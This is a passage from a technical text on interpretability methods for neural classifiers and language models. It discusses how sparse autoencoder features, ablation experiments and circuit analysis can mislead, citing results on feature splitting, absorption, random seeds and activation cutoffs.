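To explain an existing classifier, one can use its own margins in place of the probes' accuracies. Set A then scores 1.9 and set B scores 0.1. Reporting both drops as well as their difference is better, because a set that lowers the sports margin by 4.0 and the others by 2.1 would also score 1.9. An average over the other labels can hide a large effect on one of them.

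The choice of texts can affect whether a feature looks specific to one class. With a zero baseline, an inactive feature has no effect, so a feature for long runs of numbers would look specific to sport if only the sports articles in the sample contained such runs. Including business articles full of share prices would make the test fairer.

If a set affects every news label, the experimenter can test how general it is by repeating the ablation on another task the same network performs, such as sentiment classification, and on next-word prediction in ordinary text. A set that matters only for news classification should have little effect on either.

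*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much individual features affect next-word prediction in nine language models. For each model, it ablated the 50 most influential features one at a time and added up the increases in loss. The totals ranged from 0.79 nats in Gemma-2-2B to 5.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of about 0.016 to 0.11 per feature. An increase of 0.11 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 10 per cent. A typical feature would have a much smaller effect, since these were the most influential ones.

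Sports features help predict the next word in sports articles, so the ordinary text should cover many subjects. A fine-tuned BERT classifier has no next-word output, so one could instead train heads for other tasks on its frozen layers, although fine-tuning may have weakened whatever those tasks need.

### Alignment with the output weights

For features in the last layer, the classifier's weights are also informative, because feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(w_s - w_r)\cdot v_i$ directly to the margin, where $w_s$ and $w_r$ are the weights for sports and its strongest rival. On a readout path, the last features before the output should make large direct contributions. If a set lowers every margin but its features contribute little directly, it probably affects the margins through later computation.

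For a feature in an earlier layer, a small dot product with the output weights means little, because later layers may transform the feature's direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* instead normalises the direction and multiplies it by the query and key weights of each attention head in the next layer. The query product relates to what the feature's position attends to, and the key product to how much attention that position attracts. The paper then ablates the feature to test the prediction based on these products. A feature with little direct effect on the logits but a large key product might influence the label by drawing attention to its token.

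An external probe's weights are a poorer guide to a feature's effect. Even when the probe of Guo and colleagues agreed with the gradient on the sign of the effect of ablating a single feature, it overstated the size of that effect by a median factor of 7.5 to 11, depending on the model.

### A feature for every review

Some features don't clearly fit either role. For example, a feature that marks a text as a film review might be equally active on positive and negative reviews. Such a feature can't distinguish the two labels, but ablating it may still change the margin. The numbers in the table are invented.

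| Ablated feature | Drop on positive reviews | Drop on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Strong praise | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Review marker that adds a constant | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Review marker that amplifies other evidence | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The marker in the second row adds the same amount to the "positive" logit of every review. Training can cancel this with the constant term in the output layer, so the marker doesn't help distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Zero ablation on positive reviews alone would make it look like a detector of approval. Testing negative reviews too would reveal the mistake, because the marker raises their margins by the same amount. Mean ablation over reviews avoids the mistake because the feature is already at its mean.

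The marker in the third row is harder to deal with. It makes later layers respond more strongly to praise and complaints, so both kinds of decision depend on it. But mean ablation would also miss this marker, as would any method that takes replacement values from a matched review.

The choice between paired texts and zero ablation affects which features can enter a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored SAE features in Gemma-2-2B by comparing pairs of texts. Only features whose activations differed between the two texts could get a nonzero score, which left about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features for each example. This method excludes features that are equally active on both texts, even when the decision depends on them. A circuit from paired texts is therefore likely to contain less shared structure than a circuit from zero ablation for the same classifier and decision.

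Palit and colleagues describe the same first-layer feature as a film-review feature in their sentiment graphs and as a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity circuit. At least one of these descriptions must be incomplete, since few film reviews contain slurs.

The feature also had the largest coefficient in their regression for sentiment. The regression's inputs were only whether each feature was present in a text's graph, so this coefficient depends on comparing the 87 reviews whose graphs contain the feature with the other 13. Palit and colleagues ablated whole sets of features, not this one alone, so it isn't clear whether this feature resembles the second row of the table, the third row or neither.

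### General features that the decision needs

A feature that fails the test on other labels may still be essential to the decision. Suppose one feature in the news classifier makes attention carry topic words to the final position. Removing it would lower every margin, including the one for sports. An explanation of how the classifier got from the words to the label should include this feature, but an explanation of why the label was sports rather than business can leave it out, because it would have done the same for business.

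The ablations by Palit and colleagues suggest that general features can account for much of a score. Their toxicity results showed that some features affect both the probe's score and the next token. The table gives the results for their other three concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The reasoning probe separates questions that need several steps from those that need one fact, and the truthfulness probe separates true statements from false ones.

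| Concept | Original score | Change, probe's graph only | Next token changed | Change, both graphs | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 | 0% | −27.7 | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 | 0% | +10.2 | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 | 25% | −38.9 | 67% |

For truthfulness, removing the features that appear in both graphs eliminated 93 per cent of the score, while removing those found only in the probe's graph eliminated 29 per cent. The sets were similar in size (about 190 and 168 features), so size is unlikely to explain the difference. An explanation that left out features with a second use would omit most of what the truthfulness score depends on. The pattern is similar for reasoning, where the score starts below zero and ablation moves it towards zero. For sentiment, the features specific to the probe's graph matter more.

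These features are "shared" only in a narrow sense, because each second graph explains the prediction of one next token in the same text. A geography feature could help the model both judge "The capital of France is Berlin" and predict the next word, but have no wider use. The experiment also used only 50 texts per concept.

### Concepts and functions

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* suggests why some features serve many decisions. It distinguishes value-like features, which represent the same information wherever they are active, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the text supplies. For example, a feature for Paris would be value-like, and one that helps the model copy an earlier word would be pointer-like. In a sentiment classifier, "strong praise" would be value-like, while "contrast after a concession" would be pointer-like because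 it could favour either label depending on what follows "but".

The researchers studied features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed each feature in many contexts, recorded the change in the output logits each time, and asked how many directions were needed to describe these changes. If a feature has one consistent effect, the changes should all lie along a single direction. They could also lie within a few dimensions or be diffuse, meaning that no small number of directions describes them well.

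The value-like features came from a task about cities and countries. A mask was trained to select the smallest set of features that, when transferred from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris, changes the model's answer from France to Japan without changing its answers about other facts, such as the continent. The pointer-like features came from the in-context tasks in the matched-control experiment, such as copying and applying made-up labels.

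Few features of either kind had effects along a single consistent direction. Pointer-like features mostly had diffuse effects. The effects of value-like features were more often confined to a few dimensions, but rarely to one. This limits what alignment with the output weights can reveal. For example, a copying feature may raise the logit of "find" on one prompt and of "our" on another, so no fixed direction can represent its effect, even if the model needs the feature on both.

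Function features aren't necessarily shared across tasks. Most of the pointer-like features belonged to only one task, and a few recurred in several. Recurrence was more common in the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs than in the ReLU SAE. None of the pointer-like features belonged to the value-like group.

The contrast between the two kinds may also be partly an artifact of the experiment. A learned mask selected one group of features for their causal effect, while the other group was selected by how often its features were active. In the copying task, the right answer is a random word that changes with each prompt, so any feature that supports right answers will affect different logits each time. A text classifier with four labels leaves much less room for diffuse effects, because there are only three independent differences between its logits.

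### One variable in two layers

The residual stream creates another difficulty. A direction present after layer 5 remains after layer 6 unless something cancels it, so SAEs trained on the two layers will probably both contain a feature for it. A circuit may then show the first feature acting on the second.

For example, suppose that the praise feature has an activation of 2 in both layers and that each unit adds 1 to the margin. Removing the feature in layer 5 also removes it from layer 6, so the margin falls by 2. The margin also falls by 2 if the feature is removed only in layer 6 or separately in both layers. The interaction is −2 and restoration recovers the whole effect, as in a series circuit. But it is wrong to explain this as a step in the classifier's reasoning, because layer 6 has computed nothing and the same variable appears in both SAEs.

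A common way to look for copies is to compare the features' directions. In Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, the researchers start from a feature in the residual stream after some layer, with direction $v$. They compare it with every feature at three earlier points: the residual stream before the layer ($R$), the MLP output ($M$) and the attention output ($A$). At each point $P$, they compute

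$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; v \cdot v_k^{(P)} .$$

All directions have length 1, so this is the highest cosine similarity at that point. It leads to four categories:

- **Copied:** $s^{(R)}$ is high and the other two are low.
- **Processed:** $s^{(R)}$ is high, and so is $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$.
- **New:** $s^{(R)}$ is low, but $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is high.
- **Unexplained:** all three are low.

Whether a similarity counts as high depends on the layer. One feature after layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature and 0.3 with its best match in the earlier residual stream, so the rules suggest the MLP created it.

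The method uses only the SAEs' weights, so Laptev and colleagues tested it with interventions. In layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed a feature's matched predecessors and checked whether the feature became inactive. Removing the closest match succeeded more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so similarity is some evidence of causation. But when a feature had active matches at several points, they usually had to remove all of them to deactivate it. In many cases, even with no active match left, the feature was about as likely to stay active as to become inactive, so the method was missing some of its causes.

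A feature's category can also vary with the text, so a label such as "copied" may fit a feature on one text but not on another. When Laptev and colleagues sorted features by which of their matches were active on a given token, the largest group had no active match. Of the features whose only active match on some token was in the residual stream, 72 per cent had no active match on at least one other token.

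Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how many strong connections decoder cosine similarity would miss. They looked for cases where a residual-stream feature and an MLP feature together predict a feature in the next layer, then tested these cases by ablating the MLP feature. They found 38,125 strong effects between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, and in 88.0 per cent of them, neither earlier feature had a similarity above 0.7 with the later one. In a preliminary test on Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 53.6 per cent, but that test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates.

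These results are a bigger problem for using similarity to find edges than for using it to find copies, because a feature that a layer computes from two inputs need not point in the same direction as either. Two features with low similarity may still be connected, though high similarity is reasonable evidence that they are the same variable.

A later feature's activation depends on its encoder, not its decoder, which suggests another measure. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, multiply the next layer's encoder weights by the current layer's decoder directions:

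$$M = W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} .$$

The entry $M_{ji}$ estimates how strongly feature $j$ in the next layer would respond to feature $i$. It ignores the biases and the limit on how many features can be active at once, so it describes a potential connection rather than an effect in a particular text.

With ordinary SAEs, these connections are spread widely. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest connections accounted for 23 per cent of its total on average. Kaneko and colleagues trained features specifically to predict the next layer's features, which raised the figure to 55 per cent. They could then follow a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. Other features split, merged or faded out. The researchers warn that the training objective partly guarantees this concentration, so the concentration alone doesn't show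 that the chains of features are interpretable.

A more direct test for copying is to ablate the upstream feature while holding the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks between the two layers at their original values, so that only the residual stream can carry the change. If the downstream feature loses as much activation as in an ordinary ablation, it is a copy. If it keeps most of its activation, the blocks in between computed it.

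Another test is to compare how the two ablations change the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does this for matched features from two SAEs on the same layer. It penalizes a match for any change the second ablation adds and for any part of the first ablation's change that the second doesn't reproduce. Between layers, the effects may differ slightly even if the downstream feature is a perfect copy, because the upstream ablation also changes what the blocks in between compute from the feature.

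Copying also makes it harder to tell where a decision is formed. Palit and colleagues point out that a probe can be accurate in a late layer only because the stream has retained information from much earlier, so they start from the layer where the probe's score rises most steeply, not the one where it is most accurate.

### Features that several labels have in common

Some features are shared by a few labels, rather than being specific to one or common to all. Palit and colleagues found several in their probe circuits. For example, one feature in the first layer and another in layer 5 counted against toxicity and for truthfulness. The researchers suggest that these two mark neutral, factual language. A third feature counted against toxicity and for reasoning. A fourth counted against positive sentiment and for reasoning, perhaps because it responds to critical or analytical language.

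These signs come from regressions on which features were present, so they show which features predict a probe's score but not which ones influence it. Explanations for the signs are also easy to invent after the fact. One feature in layer 9 had a negative sign for reasoning and a positive sign for truthfulness. Palit and colleagues take this as evidence that step-by-step inference and factual claims have different verbal cues. But in their examples, the feature is active on common function words in many kinds of text, so the two datasets may just use those words differently.

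They also compared the graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, the two concepts they consider closest in meaning. The average overlap, measured as the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in either, never exceeded 0.07. This is weak evidence that the concepts use separate features, because graphs for different texts about the same concept also overlap little.

Zhang and Ashley's study of legal language has more labels, and they are more closely related. It uses 26 "factors" from American trade-secret law, typical fact patterns that favour one side, such as "the plaintiff adopted no security measures". A language model wrote 6,992 short passages containing a factor and 901 containing none. Two other models checked the labels, and a human audit confirmed 217 of the 220 labels checked.

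The researchers then tested how well SAE features in three language models predict each factor. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a random passage with the factor gets a higher score than a random passage without it. The table gives the average AUC across factors at the middle of the three layers they tested.

| Features in the readout | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
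| Five random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

One or five features are therefore enough to identify most factors in these passages. This doesn't show that the features are on a readout path as this section defines it, because the study includes no interventions and the models weren't making a legal decision. A classifier that used only words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so the features may track typical wording rather than the legal idea. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge both limits and propose interventions as future work.

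A few related factors had the same best feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature best predicted both whether the information could be reverse-engineered and whether the defendant had reverse-engineered it. In both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the factors for availability from public sources and disclosure in a public forum shared a best feature. The 26 factors had 24 or 25 different best features in each model. This probably understates the overlap, because a feature that ranked second for ten factors wouldn't count as shared.

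### A difference of degree

These cases suggest that readout paths and shared structure differ in degree. A simple measure is the average margin drop on other labels divided by the drop on the label being explained. It is 0.05 for set A and 0.95 for set B. A feature that affects only two related labels out of 26 would be much closer to A, and one that helps with most news topics but not with sentiment would be closer to B. No study here found a gap that divides features into two separate groups.

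Whether a feature represents a concept or a function does not determine how widely it is shared across decisions or tasks. A feature for film reviews represents a concept, yet it may affect every decision about a review. Most of the function features in Gemma-2-2B appeared in only one of the tasks tested.

A feature's place on the scale also depends on the list of labels. The reverse-engineering feature could help a classifier tell reverse engineering from bribery, but it would be of little use for telling possible from actual reverse engineering if it is equally active in both cases. A feature for rivalry and winning could be specific to sport when the only other label is science, but shared when the labels also include business and politics. Calling a feature part of a readout path is therefore informative only if we also know the labels, tasks and texts on which the experimenter compared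 its effects.

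## How the explanation depends on the dictionary

The choice of SAE also affects the explanation. SAEs trained on the same layer of the same classifier will learn different sets of features if they differ in size, sparsity rule or random starting weights. Two people using different SAEs could therefore produce different circuits for the classifier's decision on the same film review. The circuits might describe one mechanism in two ways, or at least one of them might be wrong.

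### What the features leave out

SAEs differ in how much of the evidence they leave in the error term. Suppose praise adds 3 logits to a review's margin. One SAE's praise feature captures 2.4 of them and another's captures 1.5, with the rest left in the error term. If the error term stays in place, ablating the feature lowers the margin by 2.4 logits with the first SAE and 1.5 with the second, so both ablations understate the effect of praise.

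Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on total activation, which adds to this problem by pushing activations below the values that best reconstruct the vector. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this bias in a small artificial model by keeping each SAE's active features and recomputing their activations to minimise the reconstruction error. With the penalty, the recomputed activations were on average 22.5 per cent higher than the originals, so ablating one of the original features would have removed too little. With a TopK SAE, the average hardly changed.

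Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for whether an SAE preserves a language model's predictions. They run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, without the error term, and use the bound

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta .$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's expected next-token loss, and $R(h_G)$ is the loss on a reconstruction that uses only features from a pool $G$ collected on earlier texts. $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average difference in loss between the original vectors and the full reconstruction. $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The loss has a maximum because every prediction is mixed with a uniform guess. The full certificate adds allowances for error in estimating these quantities from a limited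 sample. It is informative if its bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

The table shows results for that model, whose own loss is 5.3 bits. The last column gives the first sample size tested at which a stricter version of the certificate became informative.

| Layer | Loss on the reconstruction (bits) | Same top prediction | Text samples needed |
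|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | Never informative |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | Never informative |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | Never informative |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 47% | 150,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 10,000 |

The standard is lenient, since layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction 64 per cent of the time. Failing isn't conclusive either, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limited all the SAEs to the same number of active features per token, which may have harmed some that were trained with a different rule. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

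The certificate covers only the loss, not the meaning or causal role of any feature. But the early layers of Llama-3-8B show a risk in choosing an upstream set. If the features there can't reproduce the model's predictions without the error term, a circuit made only of those features may omit much of the mechanism.

### Split and absorbed concepts

Feature splitting occurs when one SAE has a single feature for a concept and another, often larger, SAE divides the concept among several features. If those features are active on different texts, for example one on praise for acting and another on praise for music, ablating one can have a large effect on a single review but a small average effect over a dataset.

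Splitting a feature causes more trouble when the parts are active together. Suppose a praise feature has an activation of 4 and adds 2 logits to the margin, but later layers respond no more strongly to 4 than they would to 2. Ablating the feature lowers the margin by 2. Suppose another SAE instead has two praise features with the same direction and an activation of 2 each. Ablating either one leaves the margin unchanged, because the remaining activation of 2 is enough for the full effect. Ablating both lowers the margin by 2, giving an interaction of +2. The two features therefore look like backups for each other, although the classifier has only one variable for praise.

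Feature splitting can also remove a concept from a circuit. With a pruning threshold of 0.1, a feature with an attribution score of 0.16 stays in the graph, but if it splits into two features with scores of 0.08 each, both are pruned. It is therefore worth jointly ablating features with similar directions before concluding that none of them matters.

Chanin and colleagues described a different problem, absorption, in 2024. A general feature fails to activate on some texts where its concept is plainly present, because a more specific feature activates instead. According to Bal's summary of their work, absorption arises when concepts form a hierarchy, because the training objective rewards sparsity, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't eliminate it.

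An SAE might have a general praise feature and a specific feature for "Oscar-worthy". Activating both on that phrase would be less sparse than activating only the specific one, so the SAE can include the praise direction in the specific feature and leave the general one inactive. Ablating the general feature would then have no effect on a review that calls the acting Oscar-worthy, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the classifier had not used the praise. Ablating the specific feature would remove both the praise and the reference to the award, so its label would describe only part of what it contributes.

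### Matches that never activate

An SAE feature can have almost exactly the right direction and still be inactive when its concept is present. Bal showed this with an artificial model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the other 10. Bal trained SAEs on the model's internal vectors and matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign. A cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as recovery. Bal then presented each known feature alone, in 500 examples, and checked whether its match became active.

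In the first run, which used a poor-quality SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never became active. The paper's summary describes this as up to 77 per cent of the features that pass the recovery standard, but 77 per cent is the share of all 22 pairs. The SAE's reported recovery rate was 0.11, so only about two pairs can have passed, and Bal identifies one of the 17 inactive matches as passing. A controlled rerun gives clearer figures, with 3 of 18 recovered features inactive in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one.

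The inactive matches in the rerun had cosine similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998. They came from pairs of known features that share an axis but point in opposite directions. For each pair, the SAE had learned one feature, which could be active only on the positive side of the axis. For example, one SAE feature was always active for known feature 1 and never for known feature 8, yet it counted as a match for both. Taking the sign of the cosine similarity into account would have ruled out all of these false matches.

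Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, but adding a negative multiple of its direction changed the output for known feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. So an SAE feature's direction can steer a concept that the feature never detects. In a sentiment classifier, praise and complaint might share an axis in this way. Labeling features by direction alone could then attach "complaint" to a feature that is active only on praise.

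Bal also tested 83 concepts at one layer of GPT-2 Small, using a looser standard of 0.5. Only 7 had a match that met it, and 1 of those was inactive. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, and each concept's direction came from 8 examples with the concept and 8 without it.

### Another random seed

Paulo and Belrose found that many features in one SAE have no close counterpart in an SAE trained on the same data from another random seed. Features with similar directions can still have different effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compared the effects directly. The experiments used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into vectors for its patches. Each of three settings had five SAEs trained from different seeds. For 128 features from each SAE, the experimenter found the closest one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs,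 then ablated the feature and its match separately. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the encoder's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original feature.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% | 7.8% |
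| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 69.9% | 57.5% |

When the experimenter shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the agreement was not due to chance. But many close matches failed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs agreed strongly in both encoder and decoder directions, and 208 of them failed.

One reason is that two features can have similar directions but be active on different patches. At the ablated layer, the relative squared difference between their contributions is

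$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. If $c = 0.98$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the result is 0.43, well above the limit of 0.25. Applying that limit to the formula predicted whether a pair would pass in all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The experimenter added this prediction after seeing the first results, but it was about as accurate on a second sample of features.

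Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Replacing a match with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting. However, the SAEs in each setting were the same size, and splitting may be more common between SAEs of different sizes.

The test would work for a text classifier, and the change in margin could be compared as well. The pass rates don't carry over, because they varied widely even among these image encoders, and because two ablations with different effects on the full output could still lower a particular margin by the same amount.

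### Features near the cutoff

In language models, some disagreement between circuits comes from the rule that decides which features are active. Li (2026) studied this with TopK SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. The "margin" in the title is a feature's distance from the cutoff for being active, not the classifier's margin.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Ablating an upstream feature lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.8, which is now below the third. The second feature's activation therefore falls from 3.0 to zero, and the third feature's activation rises from zero to 2.9. An attribution graph predicts that the second feature's activation will fall by only 0.2.

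In five pairs of published SAEs, each covering two adjacent layers of a small Pythia model, ablating one upstream feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When this happened, the features that became active or inactive accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations.

Li's correction uses the same gradients to predict every feature's new score and then applies the TopK rule again. In the main pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change gives 1. For a ReLU SAE, which keeps every feature with a positive score, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. The instability therefore results mostly from features competing for a limited number of places.

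More accurate predictions of feature activations made the predictions of the model's output worse. Li tested this on verb agreement by putting the predicted activations into Pythia-70M while keeping the original error term. The average error in predicting the change in the logit difference was 0.146 for the ordinary graph, 0.285 for the corrected graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features replace one another, the decoded sum can change more than the model's vector does, and a change in the error term cancels the excess. Keeping the original error term removes that cancellation. Much of the apparent change in the circuit may therefore be a change in how the SAE describes the vector. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs.

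The cutoff can also distort restoration tests. In the example, suppose the upstream ablation removed only 0.2 units along the second feature's direction. Restoring that feature from zero to 3.0 would add 3.0 units to replace a loss of 0.2, so the margin could recover even if the feature carried little of the upstream effect. In joint ablation, the second feature is already inactive, so ablating it subtracts nothing and leaves 2.8 units in the vector. This can make the joint drop too small and the interaction too negative. Both errors make drawing an edge more likely. Using the feature's score before selection avoids them, because restoration would then add back 0.2 and joint ablation would subtract 2.8.

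Li also compared graphs from different seeds. Representing each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features from a second reproduced 85 per cent of the squared edge weights among the first SAE's active features. Using only the second SAE's active features reduced this to 47 per cent. Adding back the tenth of its inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss. Two graphs can therefore look more different than their underlying connections are, because a feature just above the cutoff in one SAE may correspond to features just below it in another.

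For a single decision, one can often recompute the exact activations instead of relying on the graph's prediction. With 48 interventions on one token, recomputing took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while Li's correction took 10.3 milliseconds.

### Three families of SAEs

Published SAEs also differ in training data, size and method. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compared three SAE families on features tied to a single token. In 178 of 208 layer tests, ablating these features lowered the token's logit more than ablating controls did, but the effects elsewhere differed between families.

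The researchers checked whether an ablation affected later layers more than the controls did. They also applied the model's output weights directly to the vector at the ablated layer and ranked the tokens. If the feature's token stayed within about twice its original rank, they counted the feature as locally redundant.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with an effect on a later layer | Locally redundant features |
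|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 11 of 32 | 96% |

LlamaScope features look the most redundant, but the difference could come from the models, because these LlamaScope results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and the results for the other two SAE families come only from Gemma. They therefore don't support the paper's claim that the contrast holds on the same base model. GemmaScope and BatchTopK allow a fairer comparison. They nearly agree on Gemma-2-2B, but on Gemma-3-1B the share of redundant features is 91 per cent for one and 68 per cent for the other. So the choice of SAE can change whether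 features appear to be needed, though not on every model.

The ranking uses the vector immediately after the ablation, so this redundancy does not come from later layers compensating. The token keeps its rank because the rest of the vector still points towards it, perhaps through other features for the same token. We would expect this if an SAE had split the token's identity among several features.

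The sparsity rule alone doesn't explain the differences. For 627 pairs of features matched by token on the two smaller Gemma models, BatchTopK features had larger downstream effects than GemmaScope features, which use JumpReLU, a rule with a separate threshold for each feature. But in a test with 142 features that varied only the rule, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK ones. The differences may come from the training data, the dictionary size or some other part of the training method.

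### Are SAE features the right units?

If the features depend this much on the SAE, another unit might serve better. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that probes on SAE features do not consistently outperform probes on the raw activations, despite the extra computation. An SAE calculates its features from the activations, so it can't add information about the label and can at best make that information easier to use. The finding weakens the case for SAEs as detectors, but it doesn't show whether a classifier's own computation uses the features.

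Spanioli and David's results also show why someone might still prefer SAE features. They built short logical rules, such as "A or B, but not C", where each letter means that a particular feature is active. Over 24 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, the rules used an average of 3.8 features and reached 80.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.7 per cent for probes with about 16,000 features. The most accurate raw probe did better but did not produce a readable rule.

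The rules had an advantage in this comparison because they could use every layer and token, while the larger SAE probes used only the last token at layer 20. When restricted to the same token and layer, rules built with one of the methods were 7.6 points less accurate than the SAE probes. The rules also explain only how the new classifier makes decisions, not how Gemma would. Still, they exposed shortcuts in the datasets that would be hard to find in a dense probe.

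Neurons are a more direct alternative because they are part of the network and need no extra training. In Marks and colleagues' verb-agreement tests, circuits of neurons had to be far larger than circuits of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons of this kind used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes many internal units. The paper instead uses the MLP's internal activations, taken before the final matrix multiplication. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which gives the individual coordinates a special role in the computation.

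On the same kind of verb-agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, this change made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller until the researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as SAE features. The main comparison used LlamaScope SAEs, and tests with GemmaScope supported the conclusion. A neuron circuit also has no reconstruction error and doesn't change with an SAE's random seed.

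A small circuit may still be hard to understand. When Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found 257 influential neurons and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, usually in a way that fitted the label. Changing one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable roles, but it is weaker evidence about the other 234. The researchers say that comprehensive neuron circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

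A concept can be split across many neurons, just as it can be split across many features. Ablating one of those neurons could then have little effect, even if the neuron makes sense on its own.

SAEs retain an advantage outside the MLPs. The residual stream and attention outputs have no comparable internal neurons, so a circuit of MLP neurons doesn't show what information attention moves from "superb" to the position the classifier reads to make its decision. SAE features at least suggest what that information is. The SHIFT experiment also favours SAEs in practice, because people could identify and remove gender features but could make little sense of the neurons. Repeating the experiment with the MLP's internal activations would show whether the advantage came from the SAEs or from the choice of neurons.

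## Where the inference from ablation to mechanism fails

Whatever units make up a circuit, the case for it usually takes this form:

1. Removing the circuit's features lowers the margin.
2. Removing matched controls does not.
3. The upstream, downstream and joint drops fit a serial path.
4. The features mean what their labels say.
5. Therefore the classifier chose this label by this route.

Each premise is harder to establish than it looks, and the conclusion can be false even when all four are true.

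Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, separate four claims that researchers often conflate. Recoverability means that an SAE finds a structure specified in advance. Semantic interpretability means that a feature's description correctly predicts when the feature is active or what it does. Mechanistic faithfulness means that an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses. Behavioural utility means success at a stated task. An edit can succeed at its task, as SHIFT did, without showing how the original classifier worked.

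The fourth premise of the argument above is about semantic interpretability, while the conclusion is about mechanistic faithfulness. The survey sets out what counts as evidence for each kind of claim. The table gives shortened versions of three of the survey's entries.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected texts that activate it | Correct predictions on new texts, with and without the property | Hard counterexamples, and a description that doesn't also fit similar features |
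| The feature has this role in the mechanism | Features active together, or effects without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Counterfactual texts, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways or of the circuit's dependencies |
| The feature gives control over behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness and persistence |

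By these standards, a margin drop that someone predicted in advance is moderate evidence of a feature's role.

### An effect through a route that is normally unused

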